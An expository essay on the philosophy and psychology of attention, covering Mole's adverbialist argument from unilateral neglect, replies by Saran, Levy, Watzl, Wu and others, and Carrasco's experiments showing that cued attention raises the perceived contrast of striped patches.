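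Mole supports his premise that the same binding can take place without attention with evidence from patients with unilateral neglect. These patients, who have usually suffered damage to the right side of the brain, ignore things on the left. But figures on the neglected side can still affect how they respond to something else, an effect called priming. Some of these effects depend on what the figures mean, and the figures have that meaning only when their features are combined in the right way. Patients also experience visual illusions that depend on figures on the neglected side, and these too seem to require binding. Mole concludes that the patients bind features they are not attending to.

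The evidence from neglect makes Mole's premise plausible but does not settle the matter, and further experiments could overturn the premise. The patients may pay slight attention to the neglected side, too little to show up in what they report. Or vision may have several ways of combining features, and joining lines into a meaningful figure may be a different process from joining a colour to a shape. Mole needs the binding in neglect to be the same process as the binding in ordinary attention.

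### A recipe for more cases

Mole does not rest his argument only on binding, because a process theorist could propose a different process. He gives a general method for constructing similar pairs of cases. You start with a simple situation in which some process seems to constitute a person's attention. You then place the same process in a more complicated situation, where other activity overwhelms it or a deficit keeps it from connecting with the rest of the person's thinking. In the new situation, the process no longer constitutes her attention.

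His other main example comes from a task that the psychologist Alan Baddeley studied in the 1960s. People who try to produce random numbers tend to fall into patterns, such as counting upwards, so they have to keep switching from one way of choosing numbers to another. Attending to this task seems to consist in the switching. But if someone calculating the terms of a series made the same switch, it would suggest that her attention had slipped.

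Saran doubts this example because people can fail at a task while attending to it. One person carries a full glass of water carefully to the table and spills it anyway, and another spills it through carelessness. The person who switches strategies while calculating could be like either of them. She may have been concentrating hard and wrongly concluded that the new strategy was the right one.

Wu applied the argument to the brain. He replaced "process" with "neural mechanism", and feature binding with *divisive normalisation*, in which a neuron's response is scaled down according to the activity of surrounding neurons. He concluded that normalisation is not enough for attention and must also serve to select something for a task. Watzl presented many such examples as inductive evidence for a more general lesson. Each mechanism he reviewed also operates without attention in some circumstances,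 and explains only some of the effects of attention.

### Which processes have to be the same?

The logic of the argument is less straightforward than it looks. Saran argues that it is invalid and offers a counter-model, a situation in which all the premises are supposed to be true and the conclusion false. There are three events and two attentional processes:

| Event | Process | Is it attention? |
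|---|---|---|
| *E*₁ | *P*₁ | Yes |
| *E*₂ | *P*₁ | No |
| *E*₃ | *P*₂ | Yes |

*P*₁ stands in for feature binding, since it is attention in *E*₁ but not in *E*₂. Both instances of attention are cognitive processes, so Saran counts attention as a type of cognitive process, which makes Mole's conclusion false. He thinks the opening premise is still true because *E*₁ and *E*₃ involve different processes, so the premise does not require them to agree on whether they are attention. But the premise covers *every* pair of events. *E*₁ and *E*₂ involve the same process, yet only *E*₁ is attention, so the premise is false in this model. The model therefore does not show that the argument is invalid.

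A slightly different model shows that the argument is invalid. Suppose that attention is a process *Q*, that *E*₁ involves both *P*₁ and *Q*, and that *E*₂ involves only *P*₁. Events that share all their processes then also match in whether they involve attention, as the opening premise requires. *P*₁ still occurs with attention in *E*₁ and without it in *E*₂. All the premises are true, yet attention is a process. The argument fails because its opening premise concerns events that share *all* their processes, whereas the premises about binding establish only that the events share one process.

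In *Attention And Attentiveness*, Mole (2024) maintains that his original argument was valid. It is valid if we take each "event" to be only an episode of binding. Two such episodes involve the same processes, so if one is attention and the other is not, the conclusion follows. But Mole then needs to show that binding *by itself* sometimes constitutes attention. Treisman's experiments suggest the weaker claim that people bind colours to shapes when they attend to things.

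Saran repairs the argument differently, by adding a linking premise that if two events share all their processes of attention, either both are attention or neither is. On this premise, two events cannot share feature binding if only one of them is attention. Neglect seems to provide such a pair, so it follows that attention is not a type of cognitive process. He accepts that this version is valid but thinks it uses "processes of attention" in two different senses.

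His objection depends on distinguishing the conditions that are sufficient for something from those that are merely salient. He illustrates this with an example from Sydney Shoemaker. Philosophers often use the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever happens in the brain during pain. Yet C-fibres firing in a Petri dish would not be in pain, or put anyone else in pain. They contribute to pain only in a brain with the right wiring. The firing is the salient condition, the one we pick out when we talk about pain, but it is sufficient only together with the rest of that wiring.

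According to Saran, feature binding is salient in the same way. If "the same processes of attention" means everything that suffices for attention, then a process theorist should agree that events with the same processes cannot differ. But the person who attends to a tomato and the neglect patient share only the binding, and their brains are otherwise doing different things. If the phrase means only the salient part, then a process theorist has no reason to expect the two cases to be alike. Such a pair shows only that binding produces attention in one setting and not in another.

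This point is an objection to the recipe in general, because the recipe works by changing the setting. Mole can reply that an adverbialist would predict the need for a suitable setting. Digestion also needs one, but a working stomach only makes digestion possible and does not turn some other process into digestion. In the neglect patient, the binding does occur, and the rest of the mind seems to determine whether it counts as attention, much as a contract determines whether hammering counts as employment. Saran therefore needs the setting to consist of further processes that are part of attention, not just of surrounding circumstances.

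Saran also thinks that the argument's failure weakens the motivation for Wu's and Koralus's theories. This seems too strong in Wu's case. If normalisation is not sufficient for attention, as Saran would say, it is reasonable to ask what else is required, and Wu's selection for a task is one answer. But Wu can no longer be sure that the complete answer will not be a process.

An adverbialist could try to find two people who have all the same processes, though only one of them is attending. Biased competition suggests a possible pair. In one person, the processing of a mug dominates the processing of everything else on the desk. In the other, the same kinds of processing take place but none dominates. An adverbialist would say that only the manner of the processing differs. A process theorist would answer that coming to dominate is itself a process, and the example would not persuade anyone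 who was undecided.

### Is distraction a kind of attention?

In *Is Attending a Mental Process?*, Levy denies that Mole's cases refute the supervenience claim. Suppose you are following a train of thought when a tomato comes into view, and your visual system binds its colour to its shape. Mole would say that your experience of the tomato may be only a slight distraction, and so not an instance of attention. Levy replies that the tomato distracts you by taking some of your attention, so you are now attending, at least partly, to the tomato. Similarly, the person calculating a series starts attending to something else when she switches strategies. Levy concludes that a change in circumstances may alter *what* a person is attending to while her processes stay the same, but that Mole has not described anyone who stops attending altogether.

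Levy thinks this is enough to save process theories, but a process theorist should want more. Attention is always attention to something. If your mental processes determined that you were attending, but not whether you were attending to the tomato or to your thoughts, they would leave unexplained much of what a theory of attention should explain. Levy could avoid this by saying that your other mental processes, such as those involved in the train of thought, also help determine what you are attending to.

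Levy's reply also works less well for neglect. A patient whose visual system binds the features of a figure on the left is not distracted by that figure. She may be attending to something on the right, but the binding on the left is not part of that attending. Levy's reply concerns whether she is attending to anything, whereas Mole's premises concern whether the binding is an instance of attention.

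Watzl gives three reasons for agreeing with Levy that distraction is a form of attention. He considers someone whose attention drifts to a sound at the window. First, we ordinarily say that sounds *catch* our attention and that our attention *wanders*. Second, introspection suggests that the sound stands out in her experience as it would if she were listening to it deliberately. Third, controlled and uncontrolled attention are similar in important ways in the brain. He then argues that if drifting to the sound is attention, but not something she does attentively, there is more to attention than doing things attentively.

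Mole could answer that she starts to listen attentively once the sound has caught her. Watzl thinks this is true in some cases, but not when her mind merely drifts. Mole would then have to deny that the drifting is attention, as he does when he groups distraction with daydreaming as the opposite of attention. This fits a line of thought going back to James, who also contrasted attention with distraction.

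Mole and Henry offer adverbialists two ways to explain why distraction resembles attention. One compares distraction to counterfeit money. A forged banknote can change hands in shops as a real one does, and it could not be a forgery otherwise. Yet it is not money, so a theory of money does not have to cover it. Distraction might likewise play a role similar to that of attention without being attention. Mole and Henry acknowledge that the comparison needs considerable work. We can say that a forged note was not issued by the proper authority without first deciding whether it is money. The corresponding defect in distraction would presumably be that it does not serve the person's task, but adverbialists and their critics disagree about whether attention has to serve a task.

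Aaron Henry worked out the other explanation in his 2019 doctoral thesis. He accepts that a distracted person is attending, but says she is attending *badly*. He compares this with belief, which many philosophers think aims at truth, so that a false belief is still a belief, but a defective one. On Henry's view, attention aims to prioritize whatever is most relevant to the person's goals at the time. When a pianist's mind turns to her shopping and she presses the wrong key, she is still selecting some things over others, but in a way that fails this aim, so her error is due to a defect in her attention.

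Mole and Henry also describe the aim of attention as the elimination of distraction. This version seems circular, since distraction was supposed to be attention that fails its aim, so the version about relevance is better. A more serious difficulty is that Henry's view undermines part of the case for adverbialism. If distracted people are attending, however badly, then a process that distracts someone does not occur without attention. The recipe would no longer yield the pairs Mole needs, except where, as in neglect, something prevents the process from connecting with the rest of the person's thinking. Henry can still be an adverbialist, because he thinks attention is the selective way people guide what they do, but he would need other reasons for thinking so.

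### Disjunctions, genera and determinables

Process theorists can concede that attention is not feature binding and look for another way to relate the two. In his 2024 paper, Mole considers three such proposals and argues that none avoids his conclusion.

One proposal is that attention is a *disjunction* of processes, so that to attend is to bind features, or to switch strategies, or to do one of several other things. Jade has this structure, since a stone is jade if it is either jadeite or nephrite. The second proposal makes attention a *genus* and processes such as binding its species. Levy recommends this, and says that the genus must be a process less specific than binding or switching. The third makes attention a *determinable* process and binding and the others its determinates, as scarlet is a determinate of red.

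The neglect case is a problem for all three, provided that the patients bind features without attending to them. Every piece of jadeite is jade, every collie is a dog and every scarlet thing is red. If binding stood in any of these relations to attention, every case of binding would be a case of attention. A process theorist could narrow the list of processes so that it included binding only when people attend. Mole had already answered this in 2011. He accepted that a sufficiently detailed list might fit all the cases, but only because whoever wrote it had used the attentive manner to decide what to include.

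These objections do not apply to the idea that binding is sometimes a *part* of attention. Kneading is part of making bread, but it is not a kind of bread-making, and you can knead dough and then throw it away. In 2011 Watzl suggested that binding might likewise be one part of a larger process, so that neglect patients have the part without the whole. Mole had anticipated something like this and objected that it would make attention too complicated, because attending to an object can be fairly simple. Watzl and Levy answer that one general process need not be complicated. Someone who selects an object to act on is doing one simple thing, even if a great deal has to happen in her brain.

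This is the best reply to Mole's argument, better than Levy's own suggestion about genus and species. Mole has a good case that attention is not feature binding, and his recipe gives process theorists reason to doubt any similarly specific mechanism. But he has not ruled out that attention is a larger process, or something that the whole person does.

### What attention is essentially

Mole now presents adverbialism as a claim about the *essence* of attention, meaning what it is to be attention. He thinks some of the confusion in this debate arises because such a claim is hard to express in modal terms, meaning terms of possibility and necessity. Supervenience is a modal notion because it concerns which differences are possible.

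In 1994 the philosopher Kit Fine gave a well-known example of a property that is necessary to a thing but not part of its essence. Necessarily, if Socrates exists, he is a member of the set that contains only Socrates. But belonging to a set is no part of what it is to be Socrates, since someone could know everything about his nature without having heard of sets.

The distinction makes adverbialism easier to defend. If two people sewing on buttons match in every movement and thought, and in the timing of each, then either both must be hasty or neither can be. Haste therefore supervenes on such facts taken together, yet it is still a manner of doing things. Similarly, an adverbialist could grant that two people with exactly the same mental lives must either both be attending or both not be, and still say that attending is essentially a matter of how their mental activities go on. So adverbialism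 could be true even if Saran is right that attention depends on a process together with its whole setting.

It also makes adverbialism harder to prove. A pair of cases can show that attention is not feature binding if one occurs without the other. But if some larger process takes place whenever people attend and at no other time, no pair of cases could separate that process from attention. Adverbialists and process theorists could then agree about who is attending in every possible situation. They would disagree only about whether people are attentive because the process is going on in them or whether it merely always accompanies attention.

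## Attention as a process, an activity or a structure

Levy answers Mole's argument and also attacks adverbialism directly. In *Is Attending a Mental Process?*, he argues that people sometimes attend without doing anything that would count as attending if done attentively.

### The learner who only watches

Attentive driving fits adverbialism well. A careful driver listens for oncoming traffic, looks out for pedestrians and works out which exit she needs. She could have driven the same road without doing these things, so we can distinguish her driving from the attentive way she does it.

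Levy then imagines a learner watching her instructor drive. The learner isn't driving, so she can't be driving attentively. An adverbialist might say she is observing attentively, but Levy thinks this doesn't help, because nobody can observe anything without paying it some attention. If we say that someone observed inattentively, we mean that she observed carelessly, not that she paid no attention. Levy thinks the same is true of listening, looking and concentrating. He calls these "intrinsically attentional deeds" and argues that they leave the adverbialist with no neutral act for attention to modify.

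Mole answers that the driver's task is driving, while the learner's is learning to drive, which she could do attentively or inattentively. Levy replies that this answer works only when the observing serves some further task, and a passenger might watch the instructor for no reason at all. Even when there is a further task, it may itself need attention, as when someone thinks about an equation in order to solve it.

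Levy also considers whether to observe something is to see it attentively. He objects that seeing is a state and not something that goes on. We can say "he was watching the bird take flight", but "he was seeing the bird take flight" sounds wrong. He finds it hard to understand how a state, even a modified one, could amount to the dynamic act of paying attention.

The objection is weaker than it looks. Haste is a manner, even though nobody can rush without haste and someone who rushes less than usual is still somewhat hasty, because to rush is to do something else hastily, such as packing a suitcase. Similarly, to observe could be to do something else attentively. The adverbialist must then say what that other thing is, but it doesn't have to be seeing. While the learner's eyes are open, her visual system processes the instructor, the dashboard and the road, whether or not she attends to any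 of them. On the adverbial reading of biased competition, she observes the instructor when the processing of the instructor dominates the rest.

This reply doesn't suit adverbialists who think that, strictly speaking, people attend only to tasks, because what happens attentively is now the processing in the learner's visual system rather than something she does. The objection is also a bigger problem for cognitive unison, on which a careless observer merely comes close to attending, than for Koralus's theory, on which she attends a little. But it does not refute the general claim that Mole defended in 2024. He takes adverbialism to be about what attention essentially is, and such a claim doesn't require every attentive act to have an inattentive counterpart.

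### Running and running a mile

Levy's own view relies on a distinction that the philosopher Zeno Vendler made famous in 1957. Vendler sorted verbs by how the things they describe relate to time. Running is an *activity*, because nothing in the nature of running determines when it is over. Running a mile is an *accomplishment*, which is over when the runner has covered the mile. Philosophers have several tests for telling activities from accomplishments, and Levy applies them to the case of listening to crickets.

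| Test | Running a mile | Running | Listening to crickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a built-in endpoint? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it take time, or go on for a time? | Takes time | Goes on | Goes on |
| If an interruption ends it halfway, has the person done it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is each stretch of it another case of the same thing? | No | Yes | Yes |

If the crickets fall silent, nobody can listen to them any more. Levy says this is because attention needs an object, not because listening aims at their silence. He also distinguishes attending from *achievements* such as noticing or recognising, which often result from it. As the psychologist U. T. Place observed in 1954, people can look and fail to see, or listen and fail to hear.

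If attending is an activity, no accomplishment can be what attention is. Levy thinks that this explains why psychologists' theories keep running into counterexamples:

- Binding a colour to a shape is over once the visual system has put the object together.
- Filtering is over once the information has passed through the filter.
- A biased competition is over once one competitor has won.

Levy thinks the mistake comes from how experiments study attention. Experimenters ask people to detect, identify or recall something, and infer from success that the person was attending. They then look for a mechanism that produces this success, and so find one with an endpoint. Levy doubts that they could work any other way, and accepts that their results provide a lot of information about the effects of attention.

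One could reply that attending is an activity of the person and an accomplishment of the mechanisms inside her. Levy rejects this because it leads to odd mismatches. If something interrupted her, she would have attended but her mechanisms would not have. She could also go on attending long after her mechanisms had finished.

These mismatches are not as odd as he suggests. Walking is an activity made up of steps, and someone stopped in mid-step has walked without completing that step. Similarly, a person who watches a tomato for a minute could be repeatedly binding its colour to its shape. Levy's diagnosis also does not apply to the adverbial reading of biased competition, which equates attention with dominance, because a competitor wins at a particular moment but its dominance can last.

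The tests do not settle the dispute with adverbialists either, because hurrying passes all of them. Hurrying has no built-in endpoint, someone interrupted while hurrying has still hurried, and each part of a stretch of hurrying is also hurrying. Yet haste is the adverbialists' model of a manner of doing something. Levy is right that "attend" behaves like an activity verb, but he needs the objection about observing to show that attending is a separate activity. He also doesn't say which activity it is, and leaves open whether anyone can identify it.

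### Selecting a target and a response

Levy extends his diagnosis to the idea that attention is selection, since selecting something means reaching an endpoint. He imagines a prisoner in a cellar, blindfolded, gagged, ear-muffed and chained to a post, with nothing to perceive but a faint smell of eucalyptus. The prisoner can attend to the smell, but Levy thinks there is nothing to select it from.

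Wu, the leading defender of the idea, means a particular kind of selection. A cook with a pan, a knife and a cloth in front of her could pick up, push or wipe any of them, which gives nine combinations of target and response. To do anything, she must settle on one, such as picking up the knife. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because there are many possible targets and many possible responses. A reflex doesn't raise it. He thinks that the cook attends to the knife in selecting it to guide what she does. The prisoner has only one smell to attend to, but a defender of Wu could say that he still has many possible responses, such as naming the smell or trying to work out where it comes from.

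Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann proposed the idea in separate papers in 1987. Most psychologists since Broadbent had explained selection by the brain's limited capacity. But in the 1970s Ulric Neisser and his collaborators had trained people to perform two demanding tasks at once with little interference, and Neisser concluded that the body often imposes the limit. For example, we can't look in two directions at the same time. Allport and Neumann thought that selection also serves to keep a course of action coherent, whether someone is solving a puzzle in their head or picking up a knife.

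In a post on the Brains Blog, Wu defined attending to something as selecting it for action, which makes such selection both necessary and sufficient for attention. *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* relies only on the claim about sufficiency, which Wu thinks every experiment on attention presupposes. In one common design, people hear two streams of speech and repeat one aloud, and experimenters assume that people who do this correctly are attending to the stream they repeat. Researchers have also adapted such tasks for bees, and they credit bees with attention because bees can respond selectively to a place. Bees have no neocortex, where researchers have mostly looked for attention in primates, so the selection can be the same even if the mechanism is different.

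### Selection without attention?

Several philosophers give examples of people who select something for action without attending to it. Watzl describes someone who comes home and switches on the light in a familiar room without focusing on the switch. Cat Saint-Croix points out that when we climb stairs, we use precise information about the distance between steps but are almost never conscious of it. Wu answers that both cases involve automatic attention, which people seldom notice. People move their eyes one to three times a second, or, by his estimate, between 61,000 and 184,000 times in a waking day. Many of these movements are automatic, and few people could say where their eyes had landed a moment ago.

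Wu is right that introspection is a poor guide to automatic attention. But he could give the same answer to any example of this kind, so he needs evidence of automatic attention other than the selection itself. He appeals to textbooks that define attention as the selection of something for further processing, but Mole would not accept that definition, since he thinks selective processes can occur without attention. The psychological research Laura Bickel has cited in Wu's defence is more helpful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it indicates that a person's past dealings with similar things influence where her attention goes, as do her intentions and the prominence of objects. That makes it more plausible that attention guides habitual actions like switching on a light.

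When people watch a rapid series of items, spotting one target often makes them miss another that follows soon after, an effect known as the *attentional blink*. Joo and colleagues reported in 2009 that the effect did not occur when the later target was a pair of arrays of circles and people had to say which array had the larger average size. Denis Buehler concluded that people had selected the information without attending. Wu replies that Joo and colleagues denied only that people used *focused* attention. They thought people judge averages best with *distributed* attention, which a person directs at a whole set of things. So the experiment shows that the attentional blink affects focused attention but not distributed attention.

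The claim that attention always involves selecting something for action is harder to defend. A loud bang can seize your attention before you have done anything about it. Wu points out that people typically respond to a bang by turning towards it, and he counts such simple behaviour as action. One commenter on the Brains Blog described a patient whose anaesthetic has paralysed her but left her conscious. She attends to the pain of the operation but can do nothing about it. Wu suggested that the pain drives her thoughts, and that this thinking is the action for which she selects it. Another commenter suggested that she selects the pain for bodily action but has lost the ability to act.

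Wu's reply preserves his definition by counting thoughts a person can't help having as actions. It is then hard to imagine attention without action, so the definition becomes less informative. It is easier to defend only the claim that selecting something to guide action is sufficient for attending to it. But that claim doesn't settle what kind of thing attention is, because an adverbialist could agree that someone who selects a knife to guide her hand is attending to the knife.

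### Selecting or acting selectively

Mole and Henry distinguish two versions of selection for action, which differ on whether attention is an item or a manner. On Wu's version, an agent takes one of several paths open to her, which Mole and Henry interpret as exercising a power to go one way rather than another. On this interpretation, attention is an occurrence, such as an event or a process.

On Henry's version, acting is continually guiding what one does in light of one's goals. Irrelevant things would interfere with this if the agent did not compensate for them. Henry thinks attention is the selectiveness with which the agent guides what she does. It is a property of what she is already doing, not a further event that removes the interference, so his version is a form of adverbialism.

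The two versions differ on whether an agent who has no alternative can be attending. A pianist in the middle of a fast passage may be unable to direct her attention anywhere else. She still adjusts her touch to what she hears and ignores the coughing in the hall, so Henry would say that she is attending. To say the same, Wu has to find an alternative that was open to her. Henry's version also avoids Levy's complaint that selecting is over in an instant, because the pianist can play selectively throughout the passage.

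In an experiment by Deubel and Schneider, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, people picked up a wooden X with either the left hand, gripping the top-left and bottom-right arms, or the right hand, gripping the other two. They attended especially to the arms they were about to grip. This is what one would expect if people select targets for action, but it doesn't favour either Wu's version or Henry's. Wu can say that people selected those arms for gripping, and Henry can say that this was the selective way in which they reached.

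Carolyn Dicey Jennings and Nanay objected to Wu that some actions, such as jumping at a surprising sight, involve no selection among alternatives. *The subject of attention* (Dicey Jennings, 2012) defines attention as a process of mental selection that is within the subject's control. Dicey Jennings reaches this definition by combining work from phenomenology, psychology and neuroscience, having found each inadequate alone.

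Dicey Jennings plainly treats attention as an item, since her account involves both a process and someone who carries it out. The account has trouble explaining involuntary attention. The patient on the operating table tries to ignore the pain and can't. If control requires that she could turn away, she doesn't control her attention. Dicey Jennings could deny that the patient is attending, but that would be as surprising as Mole's denial that distracted people attend. If control instead requires only that the selection belongs to the person and not just to some part of her brain, the patient does control her attention, but control no longer distinguishes attending from many other things that happen to people, such as noticing a smell.

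### An attitude or a structure

Fearing a spider, wanting a coffee and loving a friend are what philosophers call *intentional attitudes*, because in them the mind is directed at something. Many attitudes have a proposition as their content, as when someone believes that it is raining. Attention seems to be directed at things, because one can pay attention to a siren or a colour, but "she pays attention to that it is raining" isn't grammatical. In *Is attention a non-propositional attitude?*, Watzl asks whether attention is an attitude directed at objects rather than propositions. On this view, a listener who shifts her attention from the piano to the saxophone has the attitude first to one sound and then to the other.

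Watzl raises two problems for the view, one of which concerns hallucination. A child in a dark castle can be afraid of a ghost although there are no ghosts, but she can't focus her attention on the ghost. She attends to the rustling of the wind, which she mistakes for a ghost. Attending therefore seems to require an object that exists. Suppose a patient with tinnitus complains that a high-pitched sound keeps distracting her. Her doctor can truthfully tell her that there is no sound, but Watzl thinks the doctor can't truthfully tell her that her attention only seems to be captured. If attention is an attitude to an existing object, there must be something she is attending to. It could be a mental object or an event in her brain, or perhaps a set of properties that nothing has. Watzl thinks each option has its difficulties.

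The other problem is that you can't attend to something without also seeing it, hearing it, thinking about it or having some other attitude to it. This is puzzling if attention is just one more attitude. An adverbialist could explain it by saying that attending is a way of having those other attitudes. But Watzl rejects this explanation too, because a person can attend to just one part of what she is thinking. Suppose you have always believed that Rousseau was French, and then realise that he was *Swiss*. Someone else has always believed that Switzerland produced no great philosophers, and then realises that *Rousseau* was Swiss. You both think that Rousseau was Swiss, but you are attending to different parts of that thought.

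Watzl concludes that attention is a structure among a person's attitudes, in which some have priority over others, rather than an attitude itself. This explains why nobody can attend without having other attitudes, since an ordering needs things to order. Yet attention is something more than those attitudes, because a complete list of them would leave out their order. The tinnitus patient is no longer a problem, because her auditory experience exists even though the sound doesn't, and that experience takes priority over whatever she is trying to think about.

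### One moment in a café

A woman in a café is listening to a friend. To keep the example small, suppose that her mental life at this moment has only four parts. She hears her friend's voice (*v*), sees her friend's face (*f*), hears the coffee machine (*m*) and feels a tight collar (*c*). We can write > for "has priority over", and her priorities might be:

*v* > *f*,  *f* > *m*,  *f* > *c*

It follows that *v* > *m* and *v* > *c*, because whatever has priority over the face also has priority over the things that rank below the face. The machine and the collar need not be ranked relative to each other. An ordering that can leave some pairs unranked is called a *partial order*. Since *v* comes first, she is attending above all to the voice.

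Then the machine shrieks, and the order changes:

*m* > *v*,  *v* > *f*,  *f* > *c*

Her mental life still has the same four parts, but her attention is now on the machine. According to Watzl, her attention is captured when she passively acquires a new priority structure, and she *pays* attention when she actively maintains one. If she turns back to her friend and keeps the voice first despite the noise, she is attending in this active sense. Attending is therefore an activity for Watzl, as it is for Levy, but Watzl adds that the activity consists in regulating the order of priorities in one's own mind.

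A single thought has a priority structure too. When you realise that *Rousseau* was Swiss, the part of your thinking that refers to Rousseau has priority over the part that describes him as Swiss. According to Watzl, these parts are divisions within one episode of thinking, not separate states, because nobody can refer to Rousseau in thought without thinking something about him. The order of priority is largely independent of what the thought represents, so two people can differ in their priorities while their thoughts are equally accurate. Watzl uses the same independence to explain how attention structures conscious experience.

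The theory can accommodate Levy's prisoner, who has only one smell to attend to, because he also has thoughts, fears and the feeling of the chains, and his experience of the smell can take priority over them. A more serious difficulty is to say what priority is without mentioning attention. If "*v* has priority over *f*" meant only that the woman attends more to the voice, the theory would be circular. Watzl doesn't reduce priority to anything simpler, and he even identifies the parts of a thought as those aspects of it that can make a difference to attention. He thinks attention, like perception or desire, is unlikely to be identical with any single brain process. The theory therefore describes the form attention takes, but it can't give a reductive explanation of it.

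### Is a structure a separate item?

Watzl's priority structures consist entirely in how the parts of a mind relate to one another, just as the alphabetical order of books on a shelf consists in how the books are arranged. The order is not another book, and nobody could remove it without rearranging the books. Cognitive unison also consists in how mental activities relate to one another, so the two theories are much closer than the labels "structure" and "manner" suggest.

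Watzl's argument from Rousseau doesn't separate them either. When we say "*Rousseau* was Swiss" aloud, we stress the name. Stress is a manner of speaking, even though it falls on one word. An adverbialist could say that we can likewise think a thought with the emphasis on one part of it. The argument would then rule out an adverb that applies uniformly to the whole thought, but not adverbialism.

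The two views differ most clearly over the activity of regulating priorities. Watzl holds that the woman in the café does more than listen to her friend when she keeps the voice first. A strict adverbialist would say that she is only listening, in a way that resists the noise. But her priorities can also change without any activity on her part, as they do when the machine shrieks. In such cases of capture, Watzl has a structure but no activity, and his theory comes very close to adverbialism. Only deliberate attention clearly requires him to include something that adverbialists don't recognise.

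Watzl and the adverbialists also disagree about how widespread attention is. Watzl holds that a mind without any priority structure would lack a point of view, and concludes that every conscious creature is attentive. Dicey Jennings has suggested that experts completely absorbed in what they are doing may be a counterexample. On Mole's account, by contrast, full attention is rare. But this disagreement is about how much order attention requires, and it doesn't depend on whether attention is an item.

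### A process without boundaries

Some recent theories treat attention as part of a larger process. On the *precision* theory, which Jakob Hohwy and others defend, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they turn out wrong. It gives more weight to signals that it expects to be precise, meaning that they vary little at random. In thickening fog, for example, your brain might start to rely more on hearing and less on sight. Hohwy holds that attention is nothing but this adjustment of weights. Critics object that the theory does not easily explain how people direct their attention voluntarily.

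*Outline of a Neurophilosophical Exploration of Attention* (Iennaco, 2026) starts from a related framework, active inference, which holds that organisms survive by predicting their surroundings and acting to make the predictions come true. Iennaco describes attention as a complex, embodied process of optimisation that helps an organism keep its internal condition stable. On this account, much of what we call selective attention developed from an ancient part of the midbrain that let animals turn towards some stimuli and away from others. The same basic scheme then spread through increasingly complex nervous systems. Iennaco therefore doubts that attention has a mechanism of its own, and compares it to a family of behaviours with no fixed boundaries.

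Calling attention a process does little to separate this proposal from adverbialism, because Iennaco's family of behaviours is much like White's polymorphous concept of attention. Iennaco only outlines the proposal and leaves the empirical details to later work. A full account would have to explain how attention differs from the other things an organism does to keep itself stable, such as sweating or sleeping.

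## Experiments on how attention changes appearance

Chalmers supposed that neither of his two lights changes when the observer's attention moves between them, but the attended light might still look brighter. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether it would. Helmholtz and James believed that attention intensifies a sensory impression, while Gustav Fechner, who pioneered the measurement of sensation, argued that it doesn't.

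Modern experiments at first gave conflicting answers. In 1994 Tsal and colleagues reported that attention reduces apparent contrast. A few years later, Prinzmetal and colleagues reported that it makes people's judgements less variable without raising or lowering them. Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) doubted both results, because Tsal's observers had to compare what they saw with patterns they remembered, and Prinzmetal's had unlimited time to answer, so they could move their eyes to the stimulus.

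### Two striped patches

Carrasco and colleagues showed people pairs of small striped patches with blurred edges on a grey screen. A patch's contrast depends on the luminance of its lightest stripes, *L*₁, and of its darkest stripes, *L*₂:

contrast = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

The contrast is zero if the stripes vanish into the grey, and 100 per cent if the darkest stripes give off no light.

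Observers kept their eyes on a point in the middle of the screen. A black dot flashed for 67 milliseconds, either just above where one patch was about to appear or, in neutral trials, at the central point. After a gap of 53 milliseconds, both patches appeared for 40 milliseconds, one on each side. They appeared 120 milliseconds after the flash began, about when an involuntary shift of attention peaks, and vanished before anyone could have moved their eyes to them. The observers knew that the dot was equally likely to appear above the higher-contrast patch or the lower-contrast one.

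Each patch leaned 45 degrees to the left or right, and observers reported the tilt of whichever patch looked higher in contrast. They answered with one of four keys, two for each hand, so each keypress recorded both their choice of patch and its perceived tilt. Carrasco and colleagues were interested in the choice of patch, but they wanted observers to concentrate on the tilt to reduce bias. People who think an experimenter is studying their judgements of contrast may favour the cued patch for reasons unrelated to how it looks.

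Sixty-nine students who didn't know the purpose of the study took part, along with three trained members of the laboratory. Each of the two main experiments had thirteen observers, who each completed 2,000 trials after practice. In the first experiment, one patch always had a contrast of 6 per cent, which is barely visible, and the other varied from 2.5 to 16 per cent. Carrasco and colleagues looked for the *point of subjective equality*, at which observers choose each patch half the time.

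When the dot flashed in the middle, the two patches looked equal in contrast when they really were equal. When it flashed over one patch, a cued patch of 3.5 per cent contrast matched an uncued one of 6 per cent, and a cued patch of 6 per cent matched an uncued one of 8.5 per cent. In the second experiment, which used higher contrasts, a cued patch of 16 per cent matched an uncued one of 22 per cent, and a cued patch of 22 per cent matched an uncued one of 28 per cent. Observers also judged the tilt more accurately when the dot had drawn their attention to the patch, by about 10 per cent around the point where the patches looked equal.

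Carrasco and colleagues then checked whether people just favoured the side where the dot had flashed. Involuntary attention fades within about 250 milliseconds, so they lengthened the delay between the dot and the patches to 500 milliseconds. The effect disappeared, though a preference for the dot's side should have survived the delay. They also asked ten observers which patch looked *lower* in contrast, without mentioning tilt. The observers chose the cued patch less often than the other, whereas a preference for the cued side would have led them to choose it more often.

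### Colour, spacing and size

Fuller and Carrasco used the same method with coloured patches in 2006. The cue made colours look more saturated but didn't change their apparent hue, although it helped people judge the tilt of patches defined by saturation or hue. *Color vision in ADHD* (2014) reports that cues also raised the apparent saturation of blue by similar amounts in people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

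Other ways of attending may affect hue. In *Feature-based attention warps the perception of visual features* (2023), 44 people searched for an oddly coloured item among distractors of two other colours, one of which the experimenters had made more prominent. When they later judged which colour resembled the target, their answers shifted away from the colour of the prominent distractors. Attention to a place and attention to a colour may therefore alter colour experience differently, unless the shift arose in memory or judgement.

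Gobell and Carrasco found in *Attention Alters the Appearance of Spatial Frequency and Gap Size* (2005) that an attended set of stripes looks more finely spaced and that an attended gap looks larger. Anton-Erxleben, Henrich and Treue reported in 2007 that moving patterns look larger when people attend to them. Other researchers have reported similar effects on apparent speed, flicker and the attractiveness of faces. Liu and colleagues found in 2009 that voluntary attention, which they directed with symbols in the middle of the screen, also raises apparent contrast. This matters for Chalmers's two lights because his observer shifts her attention without a flash to prompt her.

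### Sharper vision and its costs

*Visual attention* (Carrasco, 2011) reviews these findings about appearance alongside a larger body of research on performance. Montagna and colleagues (2009) had observers look for a small gap in the outline of a square. With voluntary attention, the smallest gap they could detect was about 35 per cent smaller than on the side opposite the cue. Better detection alone doesn't show that gaps look different. A person who puts on glasses can see smaller gaps, but the gaps she could already see needn't look any larger.

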